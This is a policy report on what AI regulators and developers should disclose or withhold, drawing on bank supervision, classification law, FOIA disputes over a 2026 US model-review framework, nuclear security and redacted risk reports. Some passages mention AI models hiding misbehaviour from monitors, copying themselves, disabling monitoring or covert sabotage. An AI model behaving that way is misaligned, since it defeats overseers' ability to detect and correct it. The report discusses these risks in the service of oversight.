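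In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress test results for the 19 largest American bank groups by name, estimating how much each would lose in a severe recession. The Fed found that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. No run followed, but the government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so the calm doesn't show that publication alone was safe.

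Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014) found that investors had largely guessed which banks would need capital, but not how much they would need. Share prices fell further where the shortfall was larger than expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner (2017) studied later stress tests and found unusually large price movements and heavy trading around the time the results were published, especially for riskier banks. Regulators had evidently told investors something new, even about companies that already published detailed accounts.

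Publishing bank stress test results had drawbacks too. Marcia Cornett and colleagues (2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter used as the test's starting point, then let them fall back. An AI developer could prepare for a scheduled test in the same way. Publishing the results of a lenient test can also mislead people. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and the country needed an international rescue in November, largely because of its banks.

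These results show that a regulator can publish findings about named companies every year without losing access to the underlying data, because banks must supply it by law. They are weaker evidence on whether publicity makes companies less candid, because the Federal Reserve calculates the results largely from standard figures and its own models, and still keeps examiners' letters and conversations confidential. The closest equivalent in AI would be a regulator that runs its own tests and publishes the scores but keeps its interviews with the developer's staff private.

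### The files on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, together with letters and ratings that it would normally have kept confidential. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. In late 2021, examiners had criticised its plans for a cash shortage but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. Barr concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

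Earlier publication might have helped at the end of 2021. The bank's shares were near their peak and it could have raised money easily, so investors who read the examiners' criticisms could have pressed it to fix the problems while that was still cheap. Outsiders could also have asked why a bank with such serious deficiencies had a satisfactory rating. A year later, publishing the same criticisms might have started the run sooner, because about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

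Publication might also have changed little. The bank's accounts showed that the losses on its bonds were almost as large as its shareholders' capital, and most depositors ignored this until March 2023. But only the confidential file showed that supervisors had found the bank's planning deficient and were waiting for it to improve.

Examiners might have written milder letters if they had known the letters would soon become public. The Federal Reserve avoided some of that risk by publishing after the bank had failed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether other banks have been less open with examiners since then. But the release shows that a government can promise a company confidentiality during supervision and still publish the record when the company fails and the public has to judge the regulator. An AI regulator that wants this option should write it into its agreements with developers,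 so that a later release does not break a promise.

### Judging a secrecy claim

An official should first ask what a rival could do with the information. Sarepta named particular kinds of study its competitors could run, and an AI company should likewise be able to say which step in a rival's training would become cheaper or faster, rather than just claim that the whole document is sensitive.

The information may also already be public in a research paper, a patent or the company's marketing. The Department of Justice reports that courts look for evidence of actual secrecy, such as restricted access, confidentiality agreements and sworn statements with specific facts. In one case, borrowers could not claim that a street address was confidential when it appeared on the business's website.

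Commercial secrets lose value as competitors catch up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public models, and tell the public after a short delay. A regulator can set a review date for other secrets too, because a good reason to withhold something when a model launches may expire before the next model replaces it.

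Sometimes the company's real fear is embarrassment. In 2013 a federal court held that reputational harm from news of an investigation was not a commercial interest under Exemption 4. The D.C. Circuit added in 2023 that information does not become commercial merely because its disclosure would have commercial consequences. A critical safety report may give competitors no help in building a better model but still drive away customers who dislike what they learn, which is part of the purpose of disclosure.

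Suppose the training method in the invented file on Model M uses an older model to write and grade practice problems, which cuts the cost of training by a third. A rival that knew the exact procedure for choosing problems could make the same saving, so the claim passes the first test. If no one outside the company knows the procedure and the developer is still using it, the regulator should withhold it, because none of the public benefits of a risk finding depend on publishing it.

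The regulator could still say that the developer trained Model M partly on problems written by another model, if that practice is already common in the industry. It should also disclose any effect on safety. If the method had taught Model M to hide signs of misbehaviour from its monitors, the regulator should tell the public, and could do so without explaining how to select the problems. The statement might embarrass the developer, but competitors would gain little from it.

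*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and proposes that independent auditors examine them and publish their conclusions. Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers see sensitive material under strict terms. Such audits would keep the developer's method secret, but they would help the public less if the developer could influence what the auditor publishes.

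If the developer also argues that publication would make it share less, the official should ask how else the regulator could get the information. A legal duty to report a training method makes withholding less of a danger, but a company can comply with a few vague sentences. Charnock and colleagues mention a subtler danger, that developers may examine their own practices less closely if they expect to publish unfavourable findings. A regulator can't demand records that don't exist. The regulator could reduce this risk by specifying the tests a developer must run, and by keeping staff interviews confidential while publishing the results.

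### What developers can publish at little cost

Charnock and colleagues identify four disclosures about internal use that they think would be valuable and impose little burden or risk:

- the worrying behaviours that the developer monitors its models for, and how it would respond to them;
- broadly, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- the safeguards on internal models;
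- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and the method of review.

Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before using the model widely inside the company. A similar account from another developer would give competitors little they could use.

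The case for publishing some items is weaker than the list suggests. For monitored behaviours, the paper bases its low cost estimate on private reporting to regulators, who should receive much of the information anyway. A developer could safely publish the general categories, such as a model's attempts to copy itself or disable monitoring, without the exact warning signs and detection methods.

Publishing the share of changes that experts review would reveal almost nothing about how to train a model, but a low figure could be very embarrassing. The paper suggests that more detailed data, including the defects reviewers find, may belong in private reports. There is much less reason to keep the percentage secret. A regulator could ask every developer to calculate it the same way and publish it. Otherwise, a company that counted a quick glance as expert review would look safer than one that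 reported honestly.

Information about computing power is more sensitive. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its capacity from customers to internal research, rivals might learn its strategy and speed up their own automated research. Charnock and colleagues would let developers give a normalised or general figure where possible, and otherwise share the details only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. The public also has a reason to want this secrecy, because publication could push several companies to take greater risks.

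## Classified handling and the American review of models before release

A regulator can withhold a commercial secret from the public and still show it to outside experts who promise confidentiality, but officials may show a classified document only to people with a security clearance, even if they want advice from others. In 2026 the United States made a classified test central to its review of frontier models before release. It then also refused to publish the rules of the review, partly on grounds of national security.

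### How American classification works

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets the general rules for classification. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials they authorize in writing may classify information that falls into one of eight categories. These include intelligence methods, weaknesses in infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage a leak would do.

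Officials classify information as Confidential if they reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified.

Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own test results don't become classified just because they are alarming. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapon designs, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who works them out, but it has made none for AI. If the government tested the hypothetical Model M, it could classify its own record of the test, but that alone would not stop the developer from publishing similar tests it had designed and run itself.

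Reading a classified document requires a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a specific need to know its contents. The background investigation for a clearance can take months. Clearances generally go only to American citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies.

The official who classifies a document should set a date or event on which the secrecy ends. If the official cannot set an earlier date, the usual period is 10 years, and officials can extend it to 25. Most records of historical value become public automatically after 25 years, with exceptions for matters such as weapons of mass destruction. These periods are long for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. An official could instead tie the end of secrecy to an event, such as the day the regulator stops using a test. Anyone can ask an agency to review whether a document should stay classified,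 and under the order, people with access are expected to challenge classification decisions they think are wrong.

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. This ban is hard to enforce because the people most likely to complain can't see what was classified.

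An older case about military secrecy shows the difficulty. A B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, contained little about the equipment but described maintenance failures. A federal appeals court nevertheless declined in 2005 to find that the government had deceived the judges.

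### What classification adds and what it costs

Ordinary confidentiality already has some legal force. An official who discloses a company's secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year under the Trade Secrets Act. The Espionage Act allows up to 10 years in prison for passing on information about national defence, and can apply to people outside the government. No single American law punishes every leak of classified information, but someone who leaks it usually has much more to fear than someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement.

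Classified documents also have to stay in approved rooms, safes and computer networks. This gives some protection against foreign spies, who might well want a government's collection of difficult hacking problems.

The third benefit is access to intelligence. A civilian institute can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but an intelligence agency may also know which foreign groups want such a tool and whether American networks contain those flaws. The agency will share this only with people who can keep it secret, so officials may be able to set a better threshold in private than in public.

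Classifying a test makes its mistakes harder to find. Relatively few specialists in AI or virology hold clearances, and those who do often work for the government or its contractors, so they may share the government's assumptions. Specialists without clearances cannot repeat the test. A developer's engineers may learn that their model crossed a threshold but not which of its answers mattered, so the problem is harder to fix.

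Handling classified material is also awkward in practice, because officials must either run the developer's model on secure government computers or approve the developer's computers before sending classified questions to them. A regulator should therefore classify only the parts of a file that need this protection. Model M's detailed biological record might qualify, but a statement that the model failed the test probably would not.

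### The order of June 2026 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the order's term for one with especially advanced cyber capabilities.

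The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gave this power to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The order also called for a voluntary framework, which it did not describe as classified. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together, and would give them early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq. Under Section 3(c), nothing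 in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The government was using compulsory powers at the same time. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit later filed in court, describes a directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June under export-control law. Within ninety minutes, the directive led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department first let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it chose them, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

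Officials finished the framework by the early-August deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official declined to tell Axios what it contained. According to Protect Democracy, the official said the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

The official was partly right, since American agencies don't have to publish every unclassified document. But FOIA requires them to answer requests and to publish some material without being asked, including general rules and statements of policy. The official explained the government's attitude but gave no legal reason for secrecy.

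The next day, officials previewed the framework for executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the officials said it did not yet cover models with publicly released weights, though they were considering including them. The White House had no plans to tell the public what it had told these companies, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

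Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of the review or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and its legal basis. It also asked for the participants, terms and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the June order created to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The group says in its complaint that it is not seeking the classified test or the threshold, so the dispute is mainly about the rules around the test.

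The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records, according to a declaration Protect Democracy (2026) gave the court. The group sued ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau on 1 September. In its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the group asked a judge to speed up the request. It wanted the records by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

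The hurry was reasonable because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and each release could pass through the review before anyone outside had seen the rules. Congress was also deciding whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE.

Others made their request directly to the President in a letter on 9 September, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead. Semafor counted more than two dozen signatories from the left and the right.

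The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reported on 15 September, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had joined the discussions, but very little about the policy.

That day the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four groups of records: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government still declined to produce the key documents, although it had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

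ONCD sent its answer on 30 October for all four defendants, with an index describing each record it was withholding. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index online, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises them.

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
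|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (privileged government communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

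The index didn't list any document as the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

### How strong the government's claims are

Exemption 1 covers only information that officials have properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official was wrong, or perhaps the framework contains a few classified passages, such as a description of the threshold. Officials may also have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official personally takes part in or directs the work.

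ONCD's letter said that release could cause "grave damage", which does not exactly match the wording for any of the three classification levels. A judge could ask which level applies, when it was assigned, and whether everyone who saw the framework in August had a clearance. The judge could also ask how officials came to email supposedly classified lists of partners to companies.

The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated the rule that an agency must justify secrecy in reasonably specific detail, and that other evidence in the case must not contradict its explanation. But judges are usually reluctant to overrule officials on national security. FOIA Advisor describes a case in which a court let the same export-control bureau withhold proposals to restrict trade with foreign companies, because releasing them would have revealed intelligence targets and enforcement priorities.

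The Exemption 3 claim depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. That might cover a company's description of a software flaw, but it is less obvious why it would cover a framework that officials wrote, or the names of organisations with access to a model. A valid claim could still keep all seven pages secret, because the court in the export-control case thought that an agency need not separate out harmless passages from a record that Exemption 3 properly covers.

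Exemption 5 protects internal advice so that officials can discuss a policy frankly before adopting it. The draft executive order fits that purpose well, particularly if it contains legal advice. Oddly, though, the government identified this draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Citizens still don't know what final legal reasoning, if any, the government relied on.

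A finished framework that officials have shown to companies is much harder to present as internal advice. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents, but it also has limits. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government. She criticised the government's position as allowing "governance by 'secret law'".

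The claim for withholding the 28 messages is stronger, at least for the names of customers, because the government says it derived the lists from those that companies had submitted in confidence. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain why officials could not disclose the general criteria for choosing partners. Intelligence agencies do release sensitive records in part. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case about a letter from senators to intelligence chiefs, which the CIA had already published with passages removed.

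### Secret tests and secret law

The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Publishing it would make it easier to game and could reveal which methods of attack the NSA values or which American defences it considers weak. A columnist at Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also contrasts the secrecy with the public methods used for drug approvals and car safety tests, and suspects that the government has little to hide yet because the science of AI safety is immature.

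The argument for secrecy does not cover the procedure for appealing against a designation or the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since neither would normally help a hacker. Early access to a powerful model could be worth a great deal to a bank or a security company, so officials could use it to reward friends. Allen (2026) raises this danger in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* and points to the administration's past disputes with AI companies. He works for Protect Democracy, and the group has not shown that anyone got access as a favour. But outsiders can hardly investigate this without knowing the criteria or the partners' names.

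Critics call such an arrangement secret law, meaning rules a government applies but does not let people read. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller listed the failure to publish rules as one way that lawmaking can fail, since people can't follow a rule they don't know. American law reflects the same concern. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's Exemption 5 does not let an agency withhold opinions that serve as its working law. FOIA also bars agencies from using certain unpublished rules against someone who had no actual notice of them.

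The government could reply that the framework is voluntary, not law, and that anyone who joins can read the terms. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by Daily, Halse and colleagues, quotes a White House post denying that the government was overseeing AI models, because oversight "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

This reply has some legal support. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit upheld an unpublished federal directive on airline passengers' identification after reading it in private. The judges noted that airline staff had told the passenger, John Gilmore, what he had to do, and that he faced no penalty for leaving the airport. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows the framework's terms and can refuse them without penalty has little to complain about.

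Developers may not be able to refuse freely. Mondaq warns that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and more scrutiny on national-security grounds. Anthropic had also learned in June how quickly the Commerce Department could act against a model.

According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article relaying a Politico report, ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy" for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, although AISI had been able to test OpenAI's Astra before its release. If the report is right, an unpublished American policy is delaying independent tests that could make up for the secrecy of American tests.

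The objection is weakest from a participating developer, which has been told the terms. It is stronger from a company that never had the chance to become a trusted partner and may lose business under criteria it has never seen and cannot contest. Citizens also can't consent or object to a level of risk if they don't know how the government reaches its decisions. For example, they learned only from a leak that officials had exempted models with publicly released weights, a choice about risk that people could reasonably dispute.

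The public evidence doesn't support calling the whole framework secret law, but the term fits unpublished criteria that officials use to decide who gets access. The government could answer much of the objection by publishing those criteria, its legal authority and what happens to a company that refuses. It could do this without publishing any test questions.

### How nuclear regulators divide safety from security

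The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to regulate a dangerous technology without helping people who might attack it. It publishes inspection reports on the safety of nuclear power plants and grades the problems it finds by colour, from green for the least serious to red for the most. For a security inspection, it generally publishes only a covering letter. Readers can learn from the letter that inspectors found a problem, and whether it was worse than green, but not where the weakness is.

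Much of the withheld material isn't classified. In 1980 Congress created a separate category, Safeguards Information, for details such as a nuclear plant's guard arrangements. Access requires a background check and a need to know, but not a full security clearance, and people can be penalized for disclosing the information. A similar category for AI would let a regulator consult university virologists or a company's security engineers much more easily than classification does. Congress would have to define it narrowly, or officials might use it to withhold anything embarrassing.

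The NRC's "design basis threat", the attack that a nuclear plant must be able to resist, is an even more relevant example. The NRC's public regulations describe attackers who may be well trained, willing to die, helped by an insider and equipped with a vehicle bomb, but the number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

The public part has been enough for people to argue seriously about what kinds of attack a plant should withstand, without learning how many attackers would be enough to overwhelm it. When the NRC revised the rule in 2007, after inviting public comments, critics objected that it didn't require plants to defend against attack by aircraft. They sued and lost in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

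The comparison with the NRC is imperfect. Safety problems at a nuclear plant, such as a leaking pipe, are mostly distinct from security problems, such as a gap in a fence, but a finding that an AI model can help make a pathogen is both. The NRC also regulates licensed plants under powers Congress gave it openly, whereas the American review of AI models rests on an executive order and a framework that only selected companies have seen. Still, the NRC's experience shows that a regulator can publish the main features of a threshold even when the exact figures would help an attacker.

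### What to publish about Model M's threshold

Suppose the threshold in the invented file on Model M concerns help with biological weapons. Untrained volunteers plan a series of laboratory tasks, and 10% succeed without the model. The regulator acts if at least 40% succeed with it.

The regulator should disclose that it has a threshold, since knowing this does not help an attacker. It should also publish which law or order allows it to set the threshold, who decides that a model has crossed it, and what the regulator may then do. If the legal advice mentions secret facts, the regulator can publish the conclusion without them.

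The regulator should describe the subject in general terms, as substantial help with biological weapons for untrained users. It should not disclose which pathogen the volunteers worked on or which step they found hardest.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the threshold's value, 40%, but even that case isn't very strong. The number is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know the tasks. Developers might aim for 39%, but hiding the threshold from the public won't prevent that if the regulator has told developers privately. The regulator could make gaming harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly. It should therefore publish the 40% figure with a general description of the test.

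A cyber threshold could be different. If officials had set it at the point where a model could defeat a particular American defence, an enemy who knew the threshold might learn how good an attack needs to be. The regulator could then classify the threshold, record it before testing any model, and set a date to reconsider whether it should stay secret.

The June order already meets part of this standard. It disclosed that there is a threshold for cyber capabilities and that the NSA director applies it. It cites only the President's powers under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its legal authority, which gives a citizen or a court very little to examine.

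## Publishing a report with parts removed

A finished document often contains a figure the regulator can publish in the same paragraph as details it can't. In redacted disclosure, the regulator removes specified passages and publishes the rest. This informs people only if they can tell roughly what is missing and why. The White House science office released 132 pages that were mostly blacked out, and people learned very little from them.

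### How to remove a passage

Redaction is easier if authors keep hazardous and commercial details separate from the findings, so that the findings still make sense without them. When one sentence combines a test result with a trade secret, an official has to publish both, remove both or rewrite somebody else's words, and a cautious official will remove both. Readers can suspect that findings were removed this way when a firm conclusion follows a long redaction and has no visible evidence to support it.

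Each removal needs a label where the text was. FOIA already requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and normally to mark how much they deleted and under which exemption. A useful label also briefly describes the missing content. The grounds that SB 53 allows, such as trade secrets and public safety, could cover much of any risk report, so naming the ground does little to show that a removal was justified. Readers can't judge from "trade secret" alone whether a passage matters for safety, but they can get a fair idea from "trade secret: how the developer chooses training problems."

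A company may also give a legitimate reason for removing a passage that is merely embarrassing. Readers should be suspicious if the company gives the same reason throughout the report, or uses it to withhold a test result that no competitor could use. Some labels for removed material give almost no information. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an entry that reads "[Appendix redacted]", with no indication of the appendix's subject. A fuller description can still be short. Sato, one of METR's authors, told a reader in three short lines that METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report.

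Readers can sometimes recover the removed text. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document whose blacked-out lines anyone could read by copying them into another program. Journalists at Slate later used the alphabetical index of a deposition by Ghislaine Maxwell to work out names removed from it. An official should delete the words instead of covering them, then ask a colleague who hasn't seen the original to guess what is missing.

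The regulator should keep its own copy of the full text. California leaves the full text with the developer, which makes it hard to tell later whether a version presented as the original is the one the developer redacted. The regulator can date its copy and post a hash of it, as Anthropic does for the software flaws it finds.

Someone other than the developer should compare the full report with the published version and publish an opinion on the removals. This reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise important evidence, and permission to disagree. A reviewer who depends on the developer for future work may approve every removal, so readers should look for a named reviewer, published terms and at least an occasional objection.

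Finally, the regulator should set a date to reconsider each removal, because otherwise nobody has to reopen the file. If the review depends on an event, such as a repair, the regulator should also set a fixed date in case the event never happens. Outsiders can spot a missed date more easily than any of the other faults.

### Redwood Research's proposal

A company that decides case by case what to remove can always find a reason to remove a particular passage. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that each company publish a redaction policy and follow it. The policy would allow the company to remove only important intellectual property that has little bearing on risk, and perhaps also very dangerous information. The company would have to state clearly when it had removed something readers needed to judge the risk.

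Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, thinks the document the company redacts should be a risk report rather than a safety case, which is an argument that a model is safe. Staff who have to write a safety case will tend to look for reassuring evidence, especially if the company would probably go ahead anyway. A risk report would gather the evidence on both sides, including misbehaviour by models, security incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees.

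Redwood Research considers the objection that this is too lenient on developers. If a company can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it, the public may be told that there is no compelling evidence of danger when it should be told that the company can't show its model is safe. Redwood agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but expects that requiring safety cases would produce bad ones. This matters for redaction because a one-sided document already omits unfavourable evidence without marking where.

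Outside groups with relevant expertise, publicly known members and no conflicts of interest would review the removals. They would judge whether each removal followed the policy and, separately, whether it was reasonable. The second judgment protects readers if the policy allows too much to be removed. The groups would also comment on the level of risk, based on the full text. The company could respond before publication.

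Redwood isn't certain that outsiders would do better than the safety staff at the more careful companies, but thinks it is easier to criticise a company for shutting out a particular group than for how it manages an internal team. It accepts that the process would be fairly expensive, and suggests voluntary trials in which the company at first keeps control of the information. Governments could require the full version later. In the voluntary trials, reviewers could complain about a removal, but the company would still decide. A regulator with legal powers could settle such disputes, as the FRONTIER Act would allow for some reports.

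### What Anthropic removed from its reports

Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review its first report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the public version leaves out technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and how its internal research is going. METR confirmed that the public version marks every removal in the right place.

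METR also recommended that Anthropic summarize the details removed from a passage that helped explain why Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. METR thought the details themselves should stay secret. Anthropic added a summary, which disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer model. METR considered these the only removals that mattered to its assessment.

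The next report was Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company released in February 2026. The report gives two grounds for removing text: the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal more commercial information than the public benefit justified. Anthropic's technical employees, including an internal team that tests the company's safety arguments, could read the full text, and so could some external reviewers. Anthropic promised to ask all the reviewers whether the removals were appropriate.

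METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five removed passages, each with a footnote. METR considered how much was removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the removals fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five removed passages "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", to which METR would have added operational security. In METR's view, publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. None of the removed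 information had much influence on METR's conclusions.

That is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using the five removals to hide a dangerous finding. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic never put in the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions but did not review whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information in its answers. One answer concerned a check for training environments that might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic wrote in the report that the check failed to run for a "small minority" of environments. METR wrote in its review that the figure was 4%, and that Anthropic's staff had looked at the unchecked environments themselves. Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the published score.

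METR's criticisms mostly concerned the published text. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic cited a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could do so within three months. METR pointed out that, according to another Anthropic document, five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their minds after the company followed up. Nothing had been removed from the sentence about the survey, but it would have misled readers who did not know this.

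The review had its own weaknesses. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it let METR disclose that one was under way. It also had METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about how the company had changed its training. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. METR had also reviewed two drafts of the report, from 11 February and 3 March. When METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later draft in content, though perhaps not in exact wording. Until then, readers could not assume that METR's later opinion applied to the public text.

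### How much an evaluator could publish

An evaluator with wider access has more to report, but also more to leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access much like an employee's. It sets out four levels of publication and gives reasons for and against each.

| What the public gets | Reasons for | Reasons against |
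|---|---|---|
| No information, not even that a review took place | Carries the least risk of exposing weaknesses or trade secrets, and may make developers most willing to take part | Outsiders can't judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to act on it |
| A statement naming the developer, the purpose and the dates | Gives limited assurance that an outsider looked, at little risk to the developer | Readers learn nothing about the findings and may wrongly take the review as a good sign |
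| A summary of the findings, recommendations, access and limitations | Readers can judge how much confidence to place in the findings, and the evaluator has less text to check for secrets | Readers can't examine the evidence, and a near miss may drop out because it hurt nobody |
| A detailed report with methods, evidence and open questions | Readers can test the reasoning, and other developers can learn from it | Preparation takes longer, the risk of exposing secrets is greater, and developers may refuse to take part |

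Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have limited time to correct factual errors and request narrowly defined redactions. The evaluator would control the text and disclose whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and how it would carry them out.

They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were worst, and the public would then learn only the purpose and dates. If the evaluator published the clause in advance, readers could at least draw their own conclusions when no report followed. A regulator that can require a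 review does not need to offer the clause.

### The dispute over who controls the text

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators and proposed a limit on what the company could remove from their reports. Charnock and colleagues describe his rule as allowing a developer to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

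An unfavourable finding can also be commercially sensitive, because the company may lose customers over it. The rule would achieve little if "commercially sensitive" covered that loss. It works much better if the developer has to show how a competitor could use the passage.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. But both companies sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

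Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

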